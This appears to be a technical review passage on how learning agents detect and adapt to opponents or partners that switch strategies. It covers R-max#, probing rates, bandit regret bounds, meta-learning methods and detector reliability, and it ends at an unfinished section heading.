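Random exploratory moves are the simplest form of drift exploration, but they are not directed at the parts of the opponent model that are out of date. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed R-max# to explore where the learner's knowledge is oldest. As in R-max, the learner assumes that an action in a given state earns the highest possible reward until it has tried that action there m times, and then treats the state-action pair as known. In R-max#, however, if τ rounds pass without an update to a known pair, the learner erases what it knew about that pair, assumes the highest possible reward again and recalculates its policy.

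Against Bully, the learner soon finds that cooperating earns nothing and settles on defection. After τ rounds, cooperation looks attractive again and the learner tries it. If the opponent is still Bully, the learner gets 0 and eventually returns to defecting. If the opponent has changed to Tit-for-Tat, the opponent cooperates in the next round, and the learner begins to build a new model.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that R-max# will, with high probability, learn a nearly optimal reply to the new strategy within a bounded time. The theorem sets the reset interval at

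τ = (2m|S||A|T / ε) · log(|S||A| / δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of rounds the learner plans ahead, ε sets the accuracy and δ the allowed chance of failure. For the prisoner's dilemma with m = 2, T = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 16,000 rounds, and the proof requires the opponent to keep each strategy for at least twice as long (own arithmetic). The experiments used intervals of 5 to 250 rounds, so the theorem says little about them. It also assumes that the learner will get to know every state-action pair, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues admit may not hold in some domains. It doesn't hold against Bully, because the learner can never reach a state in which Bully has just cooperated.

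The next table shows average rewards per round in 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma games where the opponent switched at random among Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully. R-max#CL combines R-max# with MDP-CL's periodic comparison of models.

| Algorithm | Switch probability 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient player | 2.323 | 2.319 | 2.331 |
| R-max#CL | 2.051 | 2.079 | 2.086 |
| MDP-CL with drift exploration | 1.944 | 1.988 | 2.046 |
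| MDP-CL | 1.696 | 1.790 | 1.841 |
| R-max# | 1.691 | 1.709 | 1.725 |

Drift exploration improved MDP-CL by 0.2 points or more, but R-max# alone did slightly worse than MDP-CL without drift exploration. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say this is because R-max# explores continuously and doesn't properly exploit what it learns. They gave each algorithm its best parameters, so a learner that had to guess them would probably do worse.

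A bargaining experiment shows how much the interval τ matters. A buyer who values an item at 10 faces a seller who at first insists on a price of 8. After 100 negotiations, the seller becomes willing to accept 6 if the buyer holds out until the third round of offers. A buyer who always offers 8 at once never discovers this. With τ = 100, R-max# averaged 2.16, while R-max, which never resets, averaged 1.79. R-max# did worse than R-max when the search was badly timed, averaging 1.64 with τ = 60 and 1.66 with τ = 160. The best interval matched the switching time, which a real learner wouldn't know.

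A search for a switch is wasted if the switch doesn't change the best reply, even if the search is perfectly timed. When the opponent switched between mixtures of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, R-max averaged about 2.9 points a round, while R-max# averaged between 2.35 and 2.75, depending on τ.

### How often should a learner probe?

The best probing frequency depends on how many points the learner loses by probing, how many it loses by missing a switch, and how often switches occur. A learner that is defecting against Bully loses 1 point by cooperating once, since it gets 0 instead of 1. If the opponent has switched to Tit-for-Tat unnoticed, the learner loses 2 points each round it keeps defecting, since it gets 1 instead of 3.

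Suppose the learner probes with probability p in each round and the opponent switches with probability h. Probes then cost p points a round on average. A switch stays hidden for about 1/p rounds and so costs 2/p points, which adds 2h/p points a round:

cost per round = p + 2h/p

The learner loses the fewest points when it probes at a rate of p = √(2h). If h = 0.01, it should probe in about 14% of rounds, and it would lose 0.28 points a round in total, half from probing and half from switches it has not yet found. It would lose 0.45 points a round if it probed in 5% of rounds, and 0.54 if it probed in half of them. If switches became four times rarer, the best probing rate would only halve. All of these figures are this report's own arithmetic.

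This calculation assumes that one probe always reveals the switch, that probing doesn't affect the opponent, that the opponent rarely switches again before the learner notices, and that the learner knows h. If the opponent's behaviour is so noisy that the learner needs four probes to be sure, both the best probing rate and the total points lost per round double. Probing at regular intervals loses fewer points than probing at random, because the average wait for the next probe is only half an interval. With h = 0.01, probing every 10 rounds would lose about 0.20 points a round (own arithmetic). However, an opponent could learn the schedule and adapt to it.

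Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, derive a similar square-root rule for bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. With K arms, L changes in T rounds and a gap of Δ between the average rewards of the best arm and the others, the suggested probing rate is

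p = √(L / (KT)) / Δ

Here L/T corresponds to h. A learner usually doesn't know L in advance, so AdSwitch, a 2019 algorithm, uses the number of changes it has detected so far. It also looks for large changes more often than small ones, because a change twice as large takes a quarter as many samples to confirm.

### The lower bound for changing bandits

A more ingenious schedule can't remove this cost altogether. Theorem 31.2 in Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2020 textbook on bandits, which Jones and colleagues restate and prove, starts with a learner that has low regret when nothing changes. There are two arms with a fixed gap Δ between them. If the learner's expected regret R_T grows more slowly than T, then for large enough T there is a changing bandit on which its regret is at least

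T / (22 · R_T)

This bandit needs no more than two change points, and the gap between its arms is never smaller than Δ.

The proof uses the same weakness as shadowing, which is that a learner with low regret rarely tries the worse arm. If we divide the game into equal intervals, there must be one in which the learner hardly tries that arm. If the worse arm becomes the better one during this interval only, the learner has too few samples to notice reliably, so it is likely to spend much of the interval on the wrong arm.

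For example, a learner with a regret of 50 over a million rounds in the fixed bandit must have a regret of at least 909 in some changing bandit. If it cuts its regret in the fixed bandit to 20, that minimum rises to 2,273. No learner can keep both regrets below about 213 (own arithmetic, which assumes that a million rounds is large enough for the theorem). The theorem guarantees only that such a changing bandit exists, so a learner may do well in many others. But an opponent that knows the learner's habits could switch when the learner is least likely to look for a switch.

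*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) had already derived a lower bound on regret for bandits with abrupt changes. In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out that good algorithms for fixed bandits try inferior arms only about log T times in T rounds. Their procedures therefore force the learner to try every arm at set intervals, pass the rewards to a change detector and restart learning after an alarm. If the changes are far enough apart, the worst-case regret is within about a factor of √(log T) of the best possible. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) instead reduces forced exploration over time and resets it when the detector finds a change.

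An agent can detect some changes without probing. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) considers a control system in which the ideal controller leaves only random noise in the output. The changes the paper covers disturb that output, so a detector can find them during normal operation, and the controller explores only after an alarm. A switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully is similarly easy to see while the learner cooperates.

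### Choosing a probe and the risk of provoking a switch

A probe helps only if the old and new strategies respond to it differently. In a test game from *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), only one of the first player's actions reveals anything about the second player's preferences, and all the others give a safe reward of 0.75. An algorithm that chose actions for the information they would reveal learned the preferences quickly, while two baselines did not and fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models try to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program and can design opponents to draw out its behaviour. Probing the program this way helped some models and did not hurt the others.

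The programs in that benchmark don't retaliate permanently after a defection, but other opponents may. *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) warns that an exploratory action can make the opponent switch, possibly harming the learner. In an extreme case, a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. To a learner that remembers only the last round, it would seem to have turned into Bully. With 100 rounds left after the probe, a single test defection would gain 1 point and then lose 200. If one partner in 100 were like this and the rest played Tit-for-Tat, the average loss from a probe would double from 2 points to about 4 (own arithmetic). R-max# does not account for this risk. Its designers acknowledge that a full reset may be unsuitable where some actions are much riskier than others, and they leave safer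 exploration to future work.

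## Can an agent adapt without detecting the switch?

An agent can also learn in advance how to adapt to new opponents, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn. The designer trains it against a large and often changing set of opponents, and the training favours policies that do well soon after the agent meets a new one. The agent then doesn't have to detect a switch explicitly, so the designer has no alarm threshold to set. However, the agent relies on whatever its training opponents had in common, so it may adapt badly to an opponent that differs from them.

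During play, some methods update the parameters of the policy network, and others update a short vector that describes the opponent. In a third group, only the record of recent games that the network takes as input changes.

### Learning how to update the policy

The simplest way to keep up with a changing opponent is to keep training during play, which researchers call tracking. However, the opponent usually changes again before the agent has played enough games to adapt. Model-agnostic meta-learning (2017) instead searches for starting parameters from which a few training steps produce a good policy. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to opponents that change from round to round.

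In training, the agent plays several episodes against one version of an opponent with its starting parameters θ. It then calculates new parameters:

φ = θ − α · ∇L(θ)

L is the loss in those episodes (the negative of the reward), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The agent then plays the next version of the opponent with φ, and the training program adjusts θ and α to improve the agent's result against that version, although the data for the update came from the previous one. In the experiments the agent took three such steps, each with its own learned step size.

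During play, θ and the step sizes stay fixed. The agent recalculates φ from recent episodes, starting from θ each time because building each update on the previous one was unstable in training. It reweights those episodes because it played them with earlier values of φ rather than θ.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' main assumption, which they state explicitly, is that games against one version of the opponent contain some information about the next. This is reasonable for drift, especially when the opponent is learning. But earlier games contain no such information about a sudden switch to an unrelated strategy, so the agent could respond only after playing against the new strategy for a while. In the experiments, the agents are also told when a round ends. One comparison agent with a memory cleared it each time the opponent's version changed, which it couldn't do after an unannounced switch.

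The main test was RoboSumo, a simulated sport in which two many-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring. The test opponent improved between rounds by practicing for 90 episodes, while the agent played only three episodes against each version. In most cases, the meta-learned agents raised their win rates within about 100 episodes (roughly 33 rounds, by our calculation), while the other agents' win rates often fell.

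The meta-learned agents' advantage depended on data being scarce. With more than 50 episodes per round, agents that used tracking learned to compete with the new opponents, while the meta-learned agents did about as well as they had with three episodes. Three update steps from a fixed starting point can change a policy only by a limited amount. This would also limit the agent against a very unusual opponent, but the experiment doesn't measure that because the test opponents came from the same kind of training as the practice opponents.

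### Taking the opponent's learning into account

The RoboSumo opponents improved by playing against themselves, so the agent could not influence their learning, although in most games it could. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that accounts for this influence. It sums three effects of the starting parameters on later reward. The current-policy term covers the first games, the own-learning term covers the agent's later policies, and the peer-learning term covers the opponent's later policies. The method of Al-Shedivat and colleagues lacks the peer-learning term, while LOLA has a similar peer-learning term but lacks the own-learning term.

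Kim and colleagues use a small game to show why the missing term matters. The agent chooses a number x and the opponent a number y. The agent's payoff is xy and the opponent's is −xy. Each player then makes one gradient step, and the agent's goal is to maximize its payoff after that step. Suppose y starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1. After the step, the agent's number is x + 0.1 and the opponent's is 1 − 0.1x. The agent does best with x = 4.95, which gives a payoff of 2.55. If it ignores its effect on the opponent's step, it keeps raising x as long as the opponent's number after the step is positive. It stops at x = 10, where its payoff is zero, less than the 0.1 it would have got with x = 0 (own arithmetic).

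Meta-MAPG was also tested in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The partner began with a randomly chosen tendency to cooperate or defect, and both players kept learning. The score was the sum of the agent's rewards over the successive policies.

| Method | Partners like those in training | Partners unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAPG | 13.77 | 11.12 |
| Without the peer-learning term | 6.13 | 7.60 |

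Meta-MAPG lost 19% of its score with the unfamiliar partners (my calculation) but stayed ahead. These partners differed from the training partners only in their starting strategies and learned by the same rule, so the test covers fairly mild novelty.

Meta-MAPG earned its high score by cooperating at first, which encouraged its partner to cooperate, and then defecting to take advantage of it. In a fully cooperative task, where two agents controlled the front and back legs of one running robot, the peer-learning term made little difference because the partner was already learning to help. Kim and colleagues also tried RoboSumo but found training very sensitive to the reward weights, and could not reproduce the earlier results with the default weights.

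*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) treats Meta-MAPG more as a possible way to steer learning toward a particular stable outcome, in games with several, than as a way to adapt quickly. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) calculates how much the best policy parameters change for a small change in κ, a number that describes the other agent's behaviour. It then multiplies that rate by the actual change in κ and adds the result to the old parameters, which gives a good starting point for further learning. The agent has to know or identify both the old and the new κ, so the method still depends on detecting the switch first.

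### A learned summary of the opponent

In another group of methods, the policy's parameters don't change during play. An encoder, usually a network with memory, turns the history of play into a short vector, which the policy takes as an extra input. During training, the encoder learns what to put into the vector and the policy learns how to use it.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) presents LILI, which uses one interaction to predict the opponent's strategy in the next. In one test, an agent had to land a spacecraft while its opponent alternated between two sets of coordinates. LILI learned to land on the pad about as fast as an agent that received the opponent's strategy directly. Three other methods landed only about half the time, because they chose directions at random or always took the same path. LILI succeeded because the opponent alternated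 in a regular pattern, which let it anticipate each switch. An opponent that switched at unpredictable times would not provide such a pattern.

In *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) consider teammates that switch policies at unpredictable times within an episode. Their framework, Fastap, generates many groups of teammates during training and clusters them by behaviour. The prior probability that a new group joins an existing cluster is proportional to the cluster's size, and some probability is reserved for starting a new cluster. For example, with existing clusters of six and four groups and a weight of 1 for a new cluster, the prior probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11 (own arithmetic). Fastap combines these priors with how well each cluster predicts the new group's actions.

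The encoder's training objective pulls the vector at every time step toward the average for the current cluster, so that the vector settles early in the episode, and pushes the averages of different clusters apart. During play, each agent estimates the vector from its own observations. The design follows a single-agent method from *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (2022), which was developed because earlier encoders responded late and unsteadily to sudden changes. In a grid world, that method adapted about ten times faster than its competitors.

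Zhang and colleagues report that Fastap outperformed several other methods on four benchmarks, with both stable and changing teammates. But its teammates changed within an episode only in the tests. After a switch, the encoder's memory therefore mixes information about two teammates, which never happened in training. The encoder may cope with this, but its training objective doesn't require it to.

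PACE, the method in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), returns to using a detector to handle this mixture. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together, where each player sees only part of the kitchen. The agent played ten episodes, and its partners changed without warning after the fifth. When a simple rule based on rewards signaled a change, the agent cleared its record of past play and began exploring again. PACE kept most of its performance despite the switch, succeeding in 43.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% when its partners stayed the same. Two methods whose policies did not respond to the partner succeeded in about 12%.

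### Adapting from the record of play

A sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, doesn't need a separate encoder. It predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, and here the items are observations, actions and rewards. The network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only because its input history grows longer. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

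There are two well-known ways to train such a model. Algorithm Distillation uses complete learning histories, in which another agent progresses from random to skilled play with one partner. The model learns to predict that agent's next action, so it should learn to improve in the same way. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of play with a partner, so it should learn to identify the partner and choose the right reply immediately.

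Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, gave both a hard test, again in a partly hidden version of Overcooked. They trained the models on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed hand-written rules, so they behaved quite differently from the training partners. Each stayed the same for 100 episodes. The table gives average scores, including those of a third model, AMAGO, which learned from the same data to maximise reward instead of predicting actions.

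| Method | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

These averages partly reflect how much the partners did by themselves. One type of partner could cook without help, and even a random player paired with it scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens. With the least helpful partners in one kitchen, the random player scored 0, while Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored −23.4, apparently because the trained models hindered their partners.

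The scores over time are better evidence about adaptation. In almost every setting they stayed flat from the first episode to the last, so the models gained nothing from more experience with their partner. To look for a simple cause, Jing and colleagues increased the record from 250 steps to 2,000, or from 2.5 episodes to 20 (own arithmetic), then showed the models the partner's actions, used larger networks and added a recurrent memory. Some of these changes helped in some kitchens, but none produced steady improvement during play.

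*CooT* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its sequence model played 50 episodes with each of 10 to 15 new partners in five Overcooked kitchens. It improved during the first 15 episodes and then stayed at that level, while PACE improved only slightly. The two results may differ because Jing and colleagues chose test partners that behaved very differently from those in training. If so, in-context adaptation works only when new partners play in ways similar to the training partners.

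Lin and colleagues represent each agent's policy as a readable computer program. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes one in response, so it doesn't have to infer the opponent's strategy from past play. A switch would appear as a change in the program's text. They tested this in simple coordination games and in a grid game where agents gather food together. The method works only if the opponent reveals the program it is actually running.

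### Choosing a reply without identifying the opponent

An agent with a library of stored responses can learn directly from experience which response earns the most after each history of play. Unlike Bayesian policy reuse, this approach doesn't require identifying the opponent first. *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther et al.) compares the two approaches in a pursuit-evasion game.

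Two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25 × 25 grid before it reaches its destination. One flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves on the ground and sees less, but only it can make the catch. Obstacles often hide the evader. The nine types of evader differ in how many steps of strategic reasoning went into their training. The simplest mixes shortest-path and random movement. For each type, the pursuers have a stored response trained against it. At every time step, they choose one of the nine responses to control their next move.

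Kalanther and colleagues compared three ways to choose the pursuers' response. In two of them, a classifier estimates the evader's type and the pursuers use the response prepared for that type. The offline classifier learned from games in which the pursuers kept the same response throughout, while the on-policy classifier learned from games in which its own estimates determined their responses. The third method, reward-based choice, used reinforcement learning to pick the response that led to the highest return, without being explicitly trained to identify the evader.

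Reward-based choice earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. These figures imply that the on-policy classifier earned about 8% more than the offline one. The on-policy classifier's estimates generally became more accurate as a game went on, but the offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five time steps, probably because switching between responses had led to unfamiliar histories.

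The reward-based agent used the response prepared for the true evader type only some of the time, and later in the game no more often than chance, about one time in nine. However, when the pursuers used a single response from the start, the one prepared for the evader won 32% more on average than the others. Each response was trained to play from the opening position, so it could work poorly when the agent switched to it partway through a game that other responses had shaped.

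To test this explanation, Kalanther and colleagues let a classifier control the choices for a while, then revealed the evader's true type so that the pursuers could use the matching response. The pursuers' return fell rapidly as the reveal came later, eventually dropping below that of reward-based choice. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because a later reveal also keeps the classifier in control for longer and leaves less time to use the information. With the longest delays, the method is almost the same as using the classifier alone, which was already known to earn less than reward-based choice.

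The evader kept the same type for the whole game, so the experiment covers unknown opponents but not switches. The reward-based agent also trained against the same nine types it later met. The result still matters for an agent that has just detected a switch. The game is well under way by then, so even if the agent identifies the new strategy correctly, its stored response may not be the best way to continue.

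### Which switches need a response?

If the aim is reward, an agent may be right to ignore some switches. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, make this precise for bandits with K arms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δₜ(a) is how much less arm a earns on average in round t than the best arm of that round. An arm becomes unsafe if, over some stretch of rounds from s₁ to s₂,

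Σ δₜ(a) ≥ √(K · (s₂ − s₁))

A significant shift occurs only when every arm has become unsafe at some point since the last significant shift. Until then, the learner could have played at least one arm throughout without much loss.

With two arms, an arm must be worse by 0.2 for about 50 rounds, or by 0.1 for about 200 rounds, before it counts as unsafe (own arithmetic). If the other arm is better by 0.2 for 30 rounds and then falls back, a learner that stays with its usual arm loses only 6 points. It might lose as much by searching for the change.

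Suk and Kpotufe then construct an algorithm, META, whose regret bound depends on the number of significant shifts rather than the total number of changes. META does not need to know either number in advance. If only 3 of 100 changes are significant, the main term of this bound is about five times smaller than in a bound that counts every change (own arithmetic). The bound also contains a factor of log³ T, which is about 780 for a game of 10,000 rounds (own arithmetic), so it is more informative for very long games than for ordinary ones.

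META still looks for changes, but it measures how much better one arm has done than another and starts over only when no safe arm remains. It also has to retry discarded arms from time to time, so it still loses some reward by probing. Its guarantee assumes that each arm's sequence of rewards is fixed in advance, whatever the learner does. Tit-for-Tat breaks this assumption, because a player that defects lowers its own later rewards. A learner that applied the definition of a safe arm to single moves could classify defection as safe because it earns more in each round, even though it destroys cooperation that would earn more over the whole game.

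### Reading a switch from an agent that gives no alarm

Agents that adapt in these ways don't explicitly signal that a switch has occurred. A designer who knows when a partner switched can measure how long the agent takes to recover. *CooT* counts the episodes until the agent earns as much as it would with the new partner if no switch had taken place. But this requires knowing both the time of the switch and that level of reward, and neither is available in a real game. The agent's choices may not reveal the switch either. In the pursuit game, the best agent's choice of response was a poor indicator of the type of evader it faced.

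A designer could train a second program, a readout, to recognise switches from the agent's internal state, such as the vector that an encoder produces. This readout would be another detector, with its own delays, misses and false alarms, and would need its own tests on games with and without switches. It could lose accuracy if its training games came from an agent that played differently. This happened to the offline classifier in the pursuit game, although that classifier used the history of play rather than an internal state.

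The agent's internal state may also lack the information needed to detect a switch. Suppose an opponent that always defects changes to defecting at random in 80% of rounds, whatever the learner does. The change is easy to see in the opponent's moves, but defecting is the best reply both before and after it. An agent trained only for reward can do equally well without recording the change, so a readout of its internal state might not detect it. Fastap's encoder is more promising because its training pushes the vectors for different clusters of teammates apart. But Fastap uses the vector to choose actions, and a designer who wanted to detect switches would still have to decide how large a change in the vector counts as one.

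*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) studies agents that each keep a profile, open to inspection, of their partner's traits, such as whether it is cooperative or competent. In one test, a scripted partner reversed its traits after 25 of 50 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' choices still improved over time and were better than those of agents without profiles, but worse than without the switch. In the stag hunt, a game in which players gain most if both take the risk of cooperating, the agents with profiles chose worse after the switch than those without. The old profile kept influencing their choices after it had become wrong. The agents had no mechanism for noticing change, and the paper proposes adding one, for instance by prompting them to consider that their partner may have changed.

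## How reliable are the detectors in tests?

Researchers have tested most of these detectors in different games, with different switching schedules and measures of success. The table lists the main tests. Its last row covers Patterns of Past Rewards, the detector Saberi Khomami and Vassileva built around the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

| Detector and game | Strategies | Known beforehand? | Switches | Signal | Delay | False alarms |
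|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP-CL, energy market | 2 | No | Once, at timeslot 100 of 250 | State transitions | 85 timeslots | Not reported |
| DriftER, energy market | 2 | No | Once, at timeslot 100 of 250 | Prediction errors | 33 timeslots | Not reported |
| BPR+, prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Yes | Once, halfway through 100 rounds | Own rewards | Within 3 rounds (Tit-for-Tat to Bully) | No rate given |
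| Ravula and colleagues' network, two predators | 6 | Yes | Unannounced; also games with none | Partner's moves | About 10 steps, set by the window | Only their effect on the team's speed |
| Bayes-ToMoP, two grid games | 6 and 24 | Yes | Every 200 episodes | Both players' rewards | Shown only as curves | No rate given |
| OPS-DeMo, predators and prey | 2 | Yes | Every 100 or 200 steps | Partner's moves | Shown only as curves | Mentioned, not counted |
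| Patterns of Past Rewards, speaker and listener | None (the task changed) | No | Once, at episode 20,000 of 40,000 | Team's rewards | 251 and 262 episodes | 11 and 8 before the change |

BPR+ had the shortest delay, but its test was also the easiest, because it had a complete library and the switch lowered its payoff at once. DriftER and MDP-CL started without a library and took tens of timeslots. Most of the opponents also switched at fixed times, far enough apart for the detector to settle between switches. The delays are also in different units. An episode in the last row has 25 steps, so a delay of 251 episodes is about 6,300 steps (own arithmetic).

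The most serious gap is in the last column. A delay means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm every round never has any delay. For example, DriftER's delay averaged 33 timeslots, but a program that raised alarms at random, one every 33 timeslots on average, would have the same mean delay and would raise about three false alarms before the switch. DriftER probably did better than random alarms, because its delays had a standard deviation of only 13.6, compared with about 33 for random alarms (own arithmetic). But we can't tell how much better without its false-alarm rate.

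Some tests use a measure that combines delay with false alarms. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* gives the share of steps in which OPS-DeMo identifies its partner's policy correctly. If the partner switches every 100 steps, a score of 90% could mean a delay of 10 steps and no false alarms, or a delay of 5 steps and 5 steps of false alarms (own arithmetic). Yang and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 runs, far more than most. They observe that Bayes-ToMoP takes longer than ordinary policy reuse to recognise a switch between fixed strategies, but they show this only in reward curves.

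### Patterns of Past Rewards

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's 2026 experiment allows a closer check of reliability because they counted alarms both before and after the change. However, they changed the task rather than a partner's strategy.

In the experiment, two agents cooperate, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the goal landmark and sends a message. The listener sees the landmarks and the message, then moves. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the listener's distance from the goal landmark. They must work out a code for the colours by trial and error, and they learn with MADDPG, a standard algorithm for training several agents together.

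At episode 20,000 the task changed in one of two ways. In the colour scenario, the landmarks changed from red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, so the agents' code might no longer work. In the reward scenario, the target became the landmark farthest from the original goal. The same two agents kept playing and learning in both scenarios. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about strategy switches, because a partner's switch could affect the rewards much more than these task changes did, much less, or not at all.

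The detector works in three stages. It first averages the last eight episode returns, which gives a smoothed return R̄. It then calculates how much that average is moving:

Vₑ = β · (R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β) · Vₑ₋₁, with β = 2/3

Here e is the episode number, and β sets the weight of the latest movement. In the last stage, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the latest 10 values of V with a sample from the 15 values before them.

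V measures how fast the average return is changing, not how high it is. If returns drop suddenly and stay down, the average moves for eight episodes and V then quickly fades. After about 40 episodes, the drop has left the test's window (own arithmetic). Yet the mean and standard deviation in the colour scenario imply that all three delays were longer than 180 episodes (own arithmetic), so the initial drop can't have caused those alarms. They may have come from unsettled returns while the agents relearned the task, or from chance.

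Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also tested two simpler detectors to see what each stage contributes. One applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test directly to the smoothed returns, and the other applies it to the raw returns. They ran each scenario three times with different random seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices. The table gives means and, for delays, standard deviations.

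| Scenario and detector | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: Patterns of Past Rewards | 251 ± 196 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward: smoothed returns | 104 ± 77 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Reward: raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Colour: Patterns of Past Rewards | 262 ± 57 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Colour: smoothed returns | 52 ± 49 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
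| Colour: raw returns | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva conclude that their detector offers a better balance than the other two. It is slower than the smoothed-return detector but raises far fewer alarms, and it detects the change, which the raw-return detector mostly misses. But in the reward scenario, only about one in 23 of its alarms was the first after the change (own arithmetic). An agent that discarded its experience at every alarm would do so about ten times before the change.

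### Are the delays shorter than chance would give?

If a detector's alarms come at random, at a steady rate, and are unrelated to the opponent's change of strategy, the average wait from the change to the next alarm equals the average time between alarms.

The smoothed-return detector's speed is not evidence that it detected anything. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. Random alarms at that rate could easily produce its delays of 104 and 52 episodes, since the average of three random waits would typically differ from 67 by about 39. It also raised slightly fewer alarms after the change than before it, 287 and 297 compared with 298 and 300 (own arithmetic).

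Patterns of Past Rewards raised about 11 and 8 alarms before the change, or one every 1,900 and 2,400 episodes. Its average delays after the change were much shorter, at 251 and 262 episodes. If alarms came at random at these rates, three delays would have such a low average in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments (own arithmetic), which suggests that the detector did respond to the change. There is no such evidence for the raw-return detector, which raised one alarm before the change and one after it over all three colour runs.

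The result for Patterns of Past Rewards is still based on three runs per scenario, and its settings may suit some of those runs unusually well. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared five settings on the same three seeds that produced the colour results. The next table adds the delay that random alarms would give at each setting's alarm rate, calculated for this report.

| Setting | Delay | Alarms before the change | Delay expected by chance |
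|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: 8 returns, β = 2/3 | 262 | 8.3 | 2,400 |
| Average over 5 returns | 674 | 21.3 | 940 |
| Average over 10 returns | 1,100 | 8.3 | 2,400 |
| β = 1/2 | 142 | 44.3 | 450 |
| β = 1 | No detection | 0 | – |

Only the chosen setting clearly beats chance on these runs. With β = 1/2, random alarms would produce delays this short about 7% of the time, and with the two other averaging windows they would do so more often (own arithmetic). Averaging over 10 returns instead of 8 made the delay four times as long but left the number of early alarms the same. This is odd, but with three runs, luck could explain much of the difference in delay. The reward scenario is a fairer test of the chosen setting because it used other seeds. The detector beat chance there too, but its delays varied so much that the standard deviation was almost as large as the mean.

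All these comparisons assume a steady alarm rate before the change. Early training may break this assumption, because returns change quickly while the agents are still learning the task. If most alarms came early, they would be rarer just before episode 20,000, and the delays expected by chance would be longer than those given here. For example, if half of the 300 alarms came in the first 5,000 episodes, the rest would be 100 episodes apart on average, and delays of 104 and 52 would still be consistent with chance (own arithmetic). Bursts of alarms separated by long quiet periods would also lengthen the delay expected by chance.

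Comparing the number of alarms after episode 20,000 in runs where the task changes with the number in runs where it never changes would settle the matter. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva made matching runs without a change and plotted their learning curves, but they don't report the number of alarms.

### Slow drift

The change in the speaker-listener task and every switch in the first table were sudden. If a change is slow, a moving reference window drifts along with it.

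Suppose a detector compares a partner's latest 10 moves with the 15 before them, and the partner's cooperation rate falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.60 over 1,000 rounds. The midpoints of the two batches are only 12.5 rounds apart, so the expected difference in cooperation rate is about 0.4 percentage points, although the total fall is 35 points. Patterns of Past Rewards makes drift even harder to notice because its calculation of V squares the movement in the smoothed return. A drop spread over 1,000 episodes moves the smoothed return by 1/125 as much per episode as a sudden drop of the same size. Squaring reduces that to about 1/15,600 (all own arithmetic), which ordinary noise would easily hide.

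MDP-CL and DriftER avoid this problem by keeping their opponent model fixed until an alarm, so the difference between the model and the opponent can build up. But a fixed model will also lead to alarms over slow changes that don't matter, and until an alarm, the learner relies on an increasingly wrong model. We don't know how long these detectors take to notice drift, because the tests in the table didn't measure it. The opponents in the RoboSumo experiments improved gradually, but the agents had no detector.

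Methods built for drift have the opposite weakness. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that WoLF-PHC suits opponents that change slowly, without sudden switches.

### Opponents that learn or react

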